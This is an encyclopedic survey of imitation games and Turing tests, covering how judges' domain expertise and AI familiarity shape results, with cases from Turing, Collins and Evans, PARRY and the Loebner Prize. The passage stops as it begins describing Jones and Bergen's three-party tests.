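# Imitation games and the judging of AI text without domain expertise

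## The imitation game and what its judge knows

An imitation game is a test in which a judge reads text from a member of some group and text from an imitator, who may be a person or a machine, then says which is which. The mathematician Alan Turing introduced the game in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think, and his version with a machine became known as the Turing test. Researchers have since run similar tests on ordinary conversation, poetry, philosophy, law and science.

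The result of an imitation game depends on the judge as well as the imitator, though people usually read it as a measure of the imitator alone. A page of fake physics may fool a reader who gave up the subject at school, while a physicist spots it at once, and nobody could predict the physicist's verdict from the other reader's. A score therefore means little unless we know who the judges were and what question they answered.

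### Turing's versions of 1948, 1950 and 1952

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) first describes the imitation game with three people and no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y. C questions them both, receives typed answers so that their voices can't be heard, and must finally decide which is the man. The man tries to mislead C, while the woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth. She cannot prove that she is the woman by saying so, because the man can say the same. When C asks about hair length, the man in Turing's example replies that his hair is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches long. Whether this answer misleads C presumably depends on what C knows about women's haircuts.

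Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether C will decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman played. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's paper for a 2004 collection, points out that C's error rate in the man-and-woman game is therefore the baseline for judging the machine. Later in the paper Turing has a man play B, and Copeland concludes that the machine's task was to pass as a human being, and probably not as a woman in particular.

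In the paper's best-known sentence, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that "an average interrogator" would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. He did not say what made an interrogator average. The 70 per cent figure was a prediction, though many people have since treated it as a pass mark. It was also fairly modest, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, and a machine that exactly met the prediction would still be identified more often than not.

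Turing had been more specific two years earlier, in a 1948 report called *Intelligent Machinery*. It describes a "paper machine", a person who follows written rules with pencil and paper and so does what a computer would do. *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test* (Łupkowski, 2019) reconstructs the experiment that closes the report. One man operates a paper machine that plays tolerable chess. Two others, A and C, are "rather poor" players. C sits in a separate room and plays against either A or the machine, with only the moves passing between the rooms. Turing thought C might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he had, and said this was an idealised version of an experiment he had actually done.

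In January 1952, a jury replaced the single interrogator in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a BBC radio discussion of the test that also included the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. The jurors "should not be expert about machines", and the machine had to fool a considerable proportion of them. They would judge many times, sometimes facing a real man, so that they could not simply answer "machine" every time. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot notes that the jury could ask anything, and that Turing put success with no questions barred "at least 100 years" away. He had forecast half that wait for a five-minute test with an average interrogator.

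The poor chess player of 1948 and the inexpert jury of 1952 reflect different requirements on judges, although Łupkowski treats them as instances of one. The chess player, C, is weak at chess, which is the subject of the test. The jurors must not know about machines, but they may be experts in any subject they raise.

### Why ordinary judges, and the case for specialists

Turing did not explain these restrictions in the passages where he imposed them, so historians have proposed reasons. Łupkowski gives the simplest, that a chess expert would recognise the paper machine too easily. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, ask why A, the human opponent, also had to be a poor player. They cite research in which weaker players relied more on searching through possible moves and stronger players on recognising familiar positions. Since a chess machine searches, a weak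 human player resembles it more closely. Both accounts could be right, because a weak C is likely to miss the small difference that remains between the machine and a weak A.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that Turing thought experts were biased against machines. Its evidence is another passage of the 1948 report, where Turing wrote that our readiness to call something intelligent depends on our own "state of mind and training" as much as on the thing itself. One man may find a machine intelligent while another does not, because the second has worked out the rules of its behaviour. This explanation has the best support in Turing's own words, but it fits the game rather awkwardly. C only has to say which player is the machine, not whether the machine is intelligent, and an expert who thinks all machines are stupid can still fail to spot one. If knowing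 the rules helps the expert spot the machine, the explanation is the same as Łupkowski's.

Gonçalves also connects the ordinary judge with Turing's forecast that "general educated opinion" would come to accept talk of thinking machines. On this account, a machine that fooled ordinary people would mark a change in public perception that experts might be too close to notice. In an earlier essay, *Passed the Turing Test*, Gonçalves (2024) accepts that non-specialist judges make the test somewhat easier for the machine, and suggests that Turing was half-seriously teasing critics who were sure of human superiority.

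There is also a philosophical reason to use an average interrogator. Proudfoot holds that Turing treated intelligence as a response-dependent concept, one that applies to a thing partly because of how it strikes observers, as some philosophers say of beauty. *Turing’s Three Senses of ‘Emotional’* gives the usual condition for such concepts, which is that the thing must appear so "to normal subjects in normal conditions". On this account, the average interrogator would be the proper judge, rather than a panel of computer scientists. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, notes that people routinely take the test to be behaviourist, meaning that only what the machine does matters, and presents Proudfoot's account as an alternative.

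Edward Feigenbaum spent much of his career on expert systems, programs that rival human specialists in one narrow field. None of them would have passed Turing's test, because none could chat about anything else. *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 2003) therefore proposes a test with expert judges that measures depth of reasoning instead of breadth. The organisers choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, the human player and the judge are both members of the US National Academies. The judge poses problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague. The conversation may stay within the jargon of the field, so that a machine does not fail merely for clumsy everyday English. The machine meets the challenge if the judge in just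 one of the three fields cannot reliably identify the human more often than by guessing.

Feigenbaum's judge is almost the opposite of the poor chess player of 1948, but the proposal doesn't specify whether the astrophysicist should know anything about computers. Like Turing's game, it tests whether a machine resembles a human, not how good its work is. Feigenbaum saw that a machine well beyond human ability would be easy to detect, because it would offer theories that no human had reached. Turing had similarly pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic.

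### What a judge may know, and what a judge may have to decide

Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject or craft that a text is about, such as physics, climbing or poetry. It includes the ability to do the field's work and the ability to talk about it as practitioners do, which sociologists call interactional expertise. AI familiarity is knowledge of how AI-written text reads and what current models can do. The closest term from 1952 is Turing's "expert about machines". A non-expert here is a judge without training or long practice in the text's domain, though they may still have a great deal of AI familiarity.

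A physicist may catch an imitator making a claim that no physicist would make, and in a live conversation will know which questions are likely to prompt such a claim. This advantage may disappear if the imitator's physics is sound. Someone who reads AI-written text every day may recognise its typical phrasing, even in an article on a subject they know nothing about. That skill goes out of date sooner than knowledge of physics, because the phrasing changes as models change.

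What the judge has to decide matters just as much. An authorship judgement is about who or what wrote a text. A preference judgement is about which text the judge likes more or rates as better. A correctness judgement is about whether what the text says is true or sound. Writers on AI often treat one kind as another, so "people preferred it" becomes "people could not tell the difference" and then "it was as good as an expert".

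In a specimen dialogue in Turing's paper, the interrogator asks a witness to add 34957 to 70764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Gonçalves attributes the error to Turing rather than to a misprint, and Turing says elsewhere in the paper that a machine prepared for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Suppose a machine gave this answer. A judge who checks the sum makes a sound correctness judgement, but may then make a false authorship judgement by reasoning that computers do not get sums wrong. Another judge, who is bad at arithmetic but knows that programmers build in pauses and errors, may identify the machine without noticing the mistake.

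Preference has no right answer to check it against, unlike authorship and, in many subjects, correctness. When the same witness declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, saying that he never could write poetry, one judge may find the reply charming and another evasive. Neither reaction settles whether a man or a machine gave the reply, and neither is a mistake in the way that 105621 is. If the public likes one poem and poets like another, it takes a further argument to show that the public has got something wrong.

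Judges use their opinion of which text is better as a clue to who wrote it, and this causes many of their errors. A reader who assumes that people write better than machines will attribute the text they prefer to a person. This works while machines write badly, but once such readers prefer the machine's text, they will repeatedly attribute it to the wrong source.

### Reading the scores

Chance level is the score that guessing would give, which is 50% with two options and 20% with five. Guessers sometimes score higher by luck, so the number of judgements matters. Someone who chooses between two options by tossing a coin will get 12 or more right out of 20 about one time in four, but will almost never get 1,200 or more right out of 2,000.

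For the same reason, failure to beat chance in a short test is weak evidence that a judge cannot tell human from machine. Suppose that, under Feigenbaum's rules, each of the three judges plays five rounds and must get all five right, which a guesser would manage once in 32 attempts. If each judge can spot the machine 80% of the time, each gets all five right only about a third of the time, and the machine wins at least one of the three contests in roughly 96% of cases. Feigenbaum did allow for repeated games with different pairs of players, and the example shows how much the result depends on them.

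A score reliably below chance is a sign that the judge has information, even though it looks like extreme ignorance. A judge who sees no difference between the texts will be right about half the time. One who is right only 40% of the time over many trials must be responding to a real difference but interpreting it backwards, so reversing all of that judge's answers would give a score of 60%.

One has to check, though, that the low score covers both AI and human texts. *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2023) reports that people identified the author of questionnaire answers correctly 76% of the time. It also cites an earlier experiment by Hämäläinen and colleagues in which readers recognised AI-written answers only 40.45% of the time. Readers who answered "human" about 60% of the time, whatever the text, would score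 about 40% on AI texts and 60% on human texts. The actual score on human texts was 54.45%, so most of the low score comes from leaning towards "human", and at most a small part from misreading a real difference.

Many studies compare two groups of judges, or two conditions, using an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If specialists are right 80% of the time, their odds of being right are 80 to 20, or 4. If non-experts are right 50% of the time, their odds are 1. The odds ratio is therefore 4, while a ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups. The specialists in this example are only 1.6 times as likely to be right (80% divided by 50%), though an odds ratio of 4 is easily misread as "four times as likely". The change in accuracy that a given odds ratio represents also depends on the starting score.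 An odds ratio of 2 raises a score of 50% to about 67%, but raises 90% only to about 95%.

Some experiments let judges say that they cannot decide. The identification ratio accounts for this by subtracting incorrect judgements from correct ones and dividing by all judgements, including undecided ones. If 12 judgements are right, 5 are wrong and 3 are undecided, the ratio is (12 − 5)/20 = 0.35. Chance is 0, perfect identification is 1, and a negative ratio means more wrong answers than right ones. With two options, a guess adds zero to the ratio on average, the same as an undecided answer, so judges gain no advantage by guessing when they are unsure. A plain percentage depends on whether undecided answers count as failures, which gives 60 per cent in this example, or are left out, which gives 71 per cent. Turing's 70 per cent corresponds to an identification ratio of 0.4 when nobody abstains.

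These figures don't show who the judges were. Suppose that 90% of the judges guess and are right half the time, while the other 10% are specialists who are right 90% of the time. The pool as a whole scores 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%. With 100 judges making one judgement each, a pool of guessers only would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. A researcher would therefore probably report that people could not tell the imitation from the real thing, even though the specialists nearly always could. The imitator comfortably meets Turing's forecast about the average interrogator, but would fail Feigenbaum's test if the specialists were the judges and played enough rounds.

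The average can be even more misleading. If the 90% who are not specialists misread the texts slightly and are right 45% of the time, while the specialists score as before, the pool scores 49.5%. That looks like pure guessing, although neither group is guessing. Researchers can detect this only by scoring the two groups separately, which requires having asked the judges what they knew.

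## Human imitators questioned by members of a group

In the imitation games run by Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, both hidden players are human. One belongs to a group, such as blind people or the physicists in one speciality, and answers honestly. The other is an outsider who pretends to belong. The judge comes from the same group, because a member should know what to ask and which answers sound wrong. If the judge cannot pick out the pretender, Collins and Evans conclude that the pretender understands the group well.

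Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, recall that Collins spent part of the late 1980s trying, without success, to prove that women would be better than men at detecting men who pretended to be women. They now think that men and women imitate each other quite well, so any difference between the judges was probably too small for such a crude experiment to detect. In later, better-designed games, both male and female judges identified the pretender more often than they would have by guessing.

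### Learning the talk without the practice

Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as playing tennis or building a gravitational-wave detector. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about the field as its practitioners do, and someone can have it without being able to do the work. Practitioners need both, because a physicist who designs mirror suspensions, for example, has to understand colleagues with other jobs. People with only interactional expertise include some sociologists, some specialist journalists, and coaches who never played their sport.

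This talk carries tacit knowledge as well as vocabulary. People use this knowledge but have not written it down, and Collins and Evans think outsiders can pick it up only by spending a long time in conversation with practitioners. Their example is an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors four kilometres long. Barish maintained that a 40-metre prototype had already brought noise down to the required level, so the big detectors only had to do the same over a greater distance. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running in a "power-recycled" configuration, which the big detectors would need to get enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that the change could bring new noise, though only of a boring technical kind. Collins had done no calculation, but he could identify a weakness in Barish's argument.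 He did not think this entitled him to a say in how LIGO was built.

The idea that someone can learn this much from talk goes back to a dispute about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers would need bodies to be intelligent. The AI researcher Doug Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described as almost totally disabled from birth yet fluent in conversation. Collins sided with Lenat about individuals but not about groups. He wrote that a society of talking lions would have no concept of a chair, because lions' knees do not bend the right way for sitting on one, but that a talking lion cub brought up by people could learn to discuss chairs. Collins and Evans call this the separation principle. A group needs both practice and language to develop its understanding of the world, whereas an individual can acquire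 that understanding, though not the ability to perform the practice, from the language alone.

The strong interactional hypothesis holds that a person with as much interactional expertise as possible would be indistinguishable from a contributory expert in any test that involves language alone. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, illustrates this with someone who has been blind and in a wheelchair since birth. By talking to tennis players at great length, this person could in principle come to understand tennis as well as someone who had played it all their life.

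Collins and Evans call the hypothesis a bold conjecture. They began testing blind people to find where it failed, and admit that they did not really believe it at the time. The hypothesis is also hard to test fairly, because a person who fails the game may just not have talked to practitioners enough, and a person who passes may have learned from something other than talk.

### Colour-blindness, perfect pitch and blindness

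The first games designed with interactional expertise in mind began in 2004, and Collins, Evans, Ribeiro and Hall published the results in 2006 as *Experiments with Interactional Expertise*. The design has two conditions. In the chance condition for colour-blindness, a colour-blind person pretends to see colours normally, and the judge and the honest player have normal colour vision. The researchers named this condition after the result they expected, that the judge would do no better than chance. In the identify condition, a person with normal colour vision pretends to be colour-blind, and the judge and the honest player are colour-blind. Here the researchers expected the judge to identify the pretender.

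Each condition helps to interpret the other. If colour-blind people passed and nobody had run the identify condition, a sceptic could say the game was so easy that anyone could pass as a member of any group.

Colour-blind people should pass as having normal colour vision because they have heard other people describe the colours of clothes, paint and ripe fruit all their lives. They know what people say about these colours even where they cannot see the difference. People with normal colour vision seldom hear colour-blind people discuss what the world looks like to them, so they know much less about what to say when they pretend to be colour-blind.

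Perfect pitch is the ability to name a musical note by ear without another note for comparison. Few people have it, and the rest of us have had little contact with them. Someone who pretends to have perfect pitch is therefore in the identify condition, and a judge who has it should expose them. Colour-blindness makes a good comparison because colour-blind imitators also lack a perceptual ability that the judge has, but they have heard people with that ability talk about it more.

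The results matched the theory's predictions. According to Cardiff University's *Publications* page, the colour-blind players were indistinguishable from people who see colour, but players without perfect pitch could not pretend to have it.

Collins and Evans then turned to people who had been blind from a very early age. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes how the three participants sat apart and exchanged text messages. The judge made up the questions, typically six to eight in games of this kind, and at the end named the pretender, said how confident they were and gave reasons. According to Collins, blind players passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted players passed as blind 13% of the time.

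The 86% figure presumably counts undecided judges as well as mistaken ones, or comes from the identification ratio. Judges who had to choose and were only guessing would mistake the blind player for the sighted one about half the time. The gap between 86% and 13% is very large however the figure was calculated, although the experiments used few people.

A reviewer in American Scientist found these experiments "rather strange" because they treat the ability to see colours, a normal capacity, as a form of contributory expertise. The objection is partly about the word "expertise", and the results don't depend on whether colour vision is called that. But it also raises doubt about how far the results generalise. Nearly everyone talks about colour, and a colour-blind person has a lifetime to absorb the talk, whereas an adult learning the language of a small scientific speciality has fewer people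 to learn from and less time.

### Collins among the gravitational-wave physicists

Collins tested this on himself. He had first interviewed physicists about gravitational waves in 1972, and he went to most of their conferences for about ten years from the mid-1990s. He could not do the calculations, build the apparatus or contribute to the papers.

A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions by email, including one about the sensitivity of a spherical detector. An intermediary passed the questions to Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist, so that nobody could see who was writing. Nine more physicists in the field were given both sets of answers, told that one was from Collins, and asked to say which. Seven said they could not tell, and the other two chose Collins as the real physicist.

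That gives an identification ratio of −0.22, but the two votes for Collins are weak evidence, because two random guesses would both be wrong a quarter of the time. The seven undecided physicists are better evidence. But all nine read the same two sets of answers, so the result depends heavily on how the one genuine physicist wrote.

Jim Giles reported the test in *Nature* in July 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". Collins objects to any suggestion of a hoax because he thinks he passed by understanding the physics. United Press International's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) quotes him as saying that people from outside a science can acquire "a kind of expertise" in it. The physicist Alan Sokal is sceptical of sociologists who study science without fully understanding it. According to Giles's report, which Collins quotes in a working paper, Sokal was struck by Collins's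 skills in physics but thought such understanding would not be enough for more ambitious sociological research.

Collins and Evans say that the test showed interactional expertise only "in so far as the test was a reasonable one", and list what it left out. The rules banned mathematical and algebraic questions. Nobody asked personal questions, such as who a player's PhD supervisor was and what he wore. The organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance. Most of these restrictions make sense if the aim is to test technical understanding separately from biography and manner, but they also prevented the physicists from using what would probably have been the easiest ways to catch Collins.

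The ban on mathematics has drawn the most criticism. In *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise*, the reviewer says one could surely tell a sociologist from a physicist by posing a mathematical problem. Collins and Evans reply that physicists do not do mathematics in meetings or when judging grant proposals, and that many physicists hardly need it. The reviewer put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work. Collins has also asked physicists how much mathematical understanding they applied when they last read a paper. He concluded that physics needs mathematics but that not every physicist needs to be good at it. He may well be right, but that doesn't justify leaving mathematics out of a test of whether someone can pass as a physicist. It supports the narrower claim that Collins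 could pass in the kind of conversation physicists have over lunch or in committee.

### The same answers marked by different readers

By 2015 Collins was attending about one meeting a year, and he suspected that his expertise had faded. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a second test, with eight new questions from a Cardiff physicist. One was which kinds of telescope astronomers should use if an alert reached them a day after the event, and why. Another was how ten times more laser power would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies.

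Nine people answered: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Several groups of readers then marked the answers in shuffled order. They gave each answer between 1 point ("Does not know GW physics") and 4 points ("Knows GW physics"), so a full set of eight answers could score from 8 to 32. The table gives the average marks.

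| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by 2 physicists from other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 22 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 18 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 18 |

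The gravitational-wave physicists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and well above everyone else. They rated the astronomers only slightly above the social scientists, even though the astronomers worked in the same department as the specialists. The two social scientists who did not know Collins's work gave everyone nearly the same mark. Collins takes this to show that the public "are very easy to fool". Two people are weak evidence for such a broad claim, but they clearly could not see the differences that the specialists saw.

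The last column is more surprising because these two readers were professional physicists, one in theoretical optics and the other in particle physics. One gave marks that were close to random. The other gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. Collins finds this puzzling and wonders whether the reader was responding to style. If so, style may have been a real sign of who was a physicist, but it didn't show how good specialists thought the answers were.

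The Physics World reviewer argued that a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist with interactional expertise. These marks are some evidence against that. Collins gave the gravitational-wave physicists 23, the astronomers 13 and the social scientists 11, a ranking much closer to the specialists' own than either outside physicist's was. But a referee reads a whole paper, including its data and calculations, and the reviewer had in mind skills that judging verbal answers to eight questions gives little chance to use.

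However, Collins was a worse judge than he would once have been. One question was about what noise a detector would avoid by being underground. Collins thought that he had the answer right and that all the physicists had it wrong. His answer was the changing pull of the air on the mirrors as wind alters its density. After many enquiries, he found that this had been correct a decade earlier, but that physicists had since come to see tiny seismic ripples in the ground as the more serious problem. He had marked down correct answers because they disagreed with his outdated knowledge. Collins and Evans had already suggested that interactional expertise decays without regular contact with practitioners.

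### Blind and sighted judges of the same accounts

In Collins and Evans's blindness games, judges looked only for people pretending to belong to the judge's own group, blind or sighted. Arsal and colleagues had every judge look for both kinds of pretender. They first asked eight blind and eight sighted people to think aloud while imagining crossing a road at an intersection with traffic lights. Each person did this twice, once honestly and once pretending to belong to the other group. One blind participant described lining up with a guide dog at the straight part of the kerb and working out whether turning cars might cut across. When pretending to be sighted, the same person described making eye contact with a driver. A sighted participant who pretended to be blind talked mostly about the beeps and countdowns at crossings.

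The researchers gave all 32 transcripts, one at a time, to three groups of judges. The groups were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people who said they did not often mix with blind people, and 39 sighted orientation-and-mobility specialists, who had worked in the education and rehabilitation of blind people for 13 years on average. The judges said whether each account was genuine or an imitation, but could not ask questions.

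Arsal and colleagues report the results as sensitivity, or *d*′, which measures how well judges separate genuine accounts from imitations, regardless of any tendency to answer "genuine". A *d*′ of zero means the judges did no better than chance. The percentages in the table are the approximate scores that a judge without this tendency would get at each *d*′. The actual judges did tend to answer "genuine", and 4,206 of their 7,072 judgements (59%) were correct.

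| Judges | Blind person or sighted imitator? | Sighted person or blind imitator? |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 0.94 (68%) | 0.24 (55%) |
| Sighted mobility specialists | 0.68 (63%) | 0.40 (58%) |
| Sighted people with little contact | 0.44 (59%) | 0.67 (63%) |

The blind judges and the ordinary sighted judges each did better on accounts of their own way of crossing the road. The blind judges beat the ordinary sighted judges at spotting sighted imitators, but did not score reliably above chance when the imitators were blind. They seem to have drawn on their own experience. Greater care or intelligence alone cannot explain their advantage, because the ordinary sighted judges did better than they did when the imitators were blind. When the blind judges correctly recognised a blind speaker, their reasons contained more words of comparison and certainty than those of the sighted groups.

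Ordinary sighted judges also did better than chance at spotting sighted imitators, but they may not have needed to know anything about blindness. Genuine accounts by blind people averaged 338 words and the imitations 184, so judges could have improved their guesses by taking longer accounts to be genuine.

The mobility specialists scored between the other two groups on both tasks. Arsal and colleagues had predicted that the specialists would be better than ordinary sighted people at recognising blind speakers, but concluded that their insight "appears not to be superior". That conclusion is too strong, because the specialists scored higher and a difference of that size would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the groups were equal. With only 39 specialists, the experiment does not settle whether years of professional contact help.

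The result that conflicts with Collins and Evans is in the second column, where sighted judges could tell blind imitators from sighted speakers when they should have done no better than chance. The format does not easily explain this, because judges who can ask follow-up questions should find imitators more easily than judges who only read transcripts. The number of judgements may explain part of it. The ordinary sighted judges made 2,176 in this condition, enough to reveal a weakness in the imitations that a small experiment would miss. Accuracy was 63%, so the blind imitators still often went undetected.

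### Groups whose members share little

The method assumes that members of a group know something that outsiders do not. Arminen, Segersven and Simonen questioned this in *Active and latent social groups and their interactional expertise* (2019), which Arsal and colleagues cite as an imitation-game study of religiosity. Members of an active group interact as members, so they build up shared talk and experience. Members of a latent group have a characteristic in common but little shared life based on it. They are poor judges because they have few markers for recognising one another.

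Regular churchgoers, for example, could ask a stranger about the order of a service or disagreements over the flower rota. People who are Christian only in that they would say so on a census form may struggle to think of a question that their atheist neighbours could not answer. If they do think of one, the honest player may get it wrong. Members of a latent group like this share little that an outsider would need to understand, so an outsider who passes as one of them has not shown much understanding.

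This complicates the interpretation of the large surveys that Collins and Evans later ran, with about 200 games per country on topics such as religion and sexuality. Collins takes a high pass rate as a sign that the majority understands the minority well, but it could also mean that the minority's members have little in common to ask about. Exposure to a group also doesn't always predict who will pass. Collins reports that white South Africans understood black South Africans much better than the reverse, although scholars had argued that the opposite was true in the United States. He was still working out why, and suggested that changing power relations might be part of the reason.

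### Objections to interactional expertise

The philosophers Selinger and Mix (2004) criticized the idea in *On interactional expertise*, soon after Collins set it out in full. They thought Collins had stretched the category until it put activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same level of knowledge, and that a stricter concept would be more useful. They also thought he misunderstood the body's role in knowledge, and that his sociological outlook made the misunderstanding worse.

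On the first point, Collins and Evans largely agree that the concept needs to be strict. They distinguish degrees of interactional expertise by how long and how deeply someone has taken part in the practitioners' conversation. They deny that parents who campaigned against the MMR vaccine had any interactional expertise in vaccine safety, however much they had read and however closely the matter affected them. They also accept Selinger and Mix's suggestion that people such as Collins may have a special skill in translating between communities, but they treat this as separate from the question of whether someone can learn a practice through talk.

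Imitation games with human imitators have not settled the argument about whether learning a language requires a body. Selinger and Dreyfus replied to the case of Madeleine that she did have a body, with a front and a back, and that this made language possible for her. Collins thought it more remarkable that she needed so little of one. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, argues that a language depends on the bodies of the people who speak it, but that an individual can learn it without having such a body. Selinger challenged him to show how an entity with no body at all could become fluent in any language.

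Arsal and colleagues relate their results to this debate. A sighted person can get some idea of blindness by closing their eyes, but a person born blind has no way to try out sight. Dreyfus would therefore have expected people born blind to fail at passing as sighted. A less philosophical explanation is that sighted people constantly talk about colours but hardly ever explain to one another how they cross a road, so a blind person could spend a lifetime talking with them and hear very little about it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because it did not measure what the blind participants had heard. Collins and Evans have retreated slightly from the strong interactional hypothesis, which they now think needs modification because some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops.

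Goddiksen's 2014 criticisms concern where interactional expertise comes from and how to tell whether somebody has it. According to Collins and Evans, Goddiksen argues that they changed their definition when they made passing the imitation game a requirement. Goddiksen also doubts that the language of a field depends on continual contact with people who practise it, and accepts that students can acquire interactional expertise through ordinary classroom teaching.

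Collins and Evans reply that someone who has learned physics in a classroom may be an expert in physics as teachers present it, but has not absorbed the tacit knowledge that researchers pass on in conversation. The 2015 marks give this reply some support. The astronomers had far more than a classroom education in physics, yet the specialists marked the astronomers' answers only a little higher than those of the social scientists. One of the two outside physicists who marked the answers did so almost at random, though the other picked out the specialists. Collins's mistake about underground detectors also suggests that an outsider needs to keep in touch with the field, though a physicist who had stopped reading and attending meetings might have made the same mistake.

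Collins and Evans say that their definition never required anyone to pass the game. They consider passing an impossibly high standard for most researchers who study a scientific community, because few can spend a decade on it as Collins did. They suggest that such researchers ask themselves whether they could pass in ideal circumstances and, if not, which questions they would fail. Most of their experiments compare the pass rates of groups, so they cannot show whether a particular blind or colour-blind player had interactional expertise.

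## Conversation tests of machines since 1972

### Psychiatrists and a program that imitated paranoia

The first conversational program to face a test like Turing's was PARRY, which imitated a psychiatric patient with paranoia. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford University described it in 1971. PARRY searched each sentence the interviewer typed for signs of ill will. An insult raised a variable called anger, a threat raised one called fear, and either raised a third called mistrust. Friendly or neutral remarks lowered all three. The program then picked a ready-made reply from a list matched to the topic and the current levels. One version expressed delusions about the Mafia, and a milder one expressed only suspicion.

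Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype. To avoid irrelevant questions, Colby's team did not tell them beforehand that one of the two might be a program. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the computer (*Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients*, 1972). Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right (51%). Because psychiatrists are experts on patients rather than programs, Colby and Hilf also asked 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right (48%).

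Neither domain expertise nor AI familiarity seems to have helped, but the test gave both groups little evidence to judge by. The interviewers had no reason to ask the questions that would have exposed a program. A member of Colby's team also corrected misspelled questions before PARRY received them. All the human interviews came from only three patients, one of whom took part six times.

Some of the interviewers' expertise may even have helped PARRY. *Validation* (1974), Colby's draft of a book chapter, includes comments the interviewers made during the conversations. One asked PARRY whether he had been actively trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY replied that no one has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that this did not follow, but suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. More likely, PARRY had not understood the question. An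 interviewer who knew less about paranoia would not have been able to explain the reply as defensiveness.

Colby then built a version of PARRY that chose its replies at random. Psychiatrists did no better against this program, with 34 right out of 69 (49%). Colby concluded that the test was weak, since even a bad imitation could pass it. In the same mailing, the psychiatrists also rated the replies for particular symptoms, and they rated the random program higher than the patients for failure to understand language, disordered thought and bizarreness. They saw a difference but probably had trouble knowing what it meant, because a reply that makes no sense could come from a bad program or a disturbed patient.

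Colby and Hilf thought the ideal judges might be experts in both psychiatry and computer science who conducted the interviews themselves. They admitted that PARRY would fail such a test.

### The Loebner Prize of 1991

Hugh Loebner offered a prize for the first program to pass a Turing test, and the first contest took place in 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston, according to *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016). Under the early rules, as summarised in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025), a judge talked to one partner at a time, human or machine, and only about a single topic that the partner had chosen. The judges then ranked their partners by how human they seemed. Passing the test would earn $100,000, and the best program in each contest won a smaller prize.

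The judges were lay people, and some of them took one of the human participants, a Shakespeare enthusiast, for a machine because she knew so much about Shakespeare. Another enthusiast could have avoided this mistake by knowing how much such people can remember, and so could someone who knew how badly the chatbots of 1991 handled an informed conversation on any subject.

Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, argues that the competition had no clear purpose, that its design prevented any useful outcome, and that the technology was not ready for it. The rules support the second complaint. They limited each program to one topic, so it needed only a stock of remarks about that topic, whereas Turing's interrogator could move from sonnets to arithmetic to chess. They also ranked the programs, which produces a winner however bad all of them are.

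The Loebner contest switched to the three-party format in 2004 and ended in 2019. In 2014, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, using Turing's prediction about the average interrogator as the pass mark. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and Copeland suggested that this made the judges more tolerant of its poor conversation.

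### Jones and Bergen's three-party tests

A three-party test is harder for the machine than the early Loebner format because the judge can compare the machine directly with a person. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 such games, each lasting up to five minutes, for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each participant played four rounds as the judge and four as the human player. The judge chatted with both players on a split screen, then picked the one they thought was human, rated their confidence and explained their choice.

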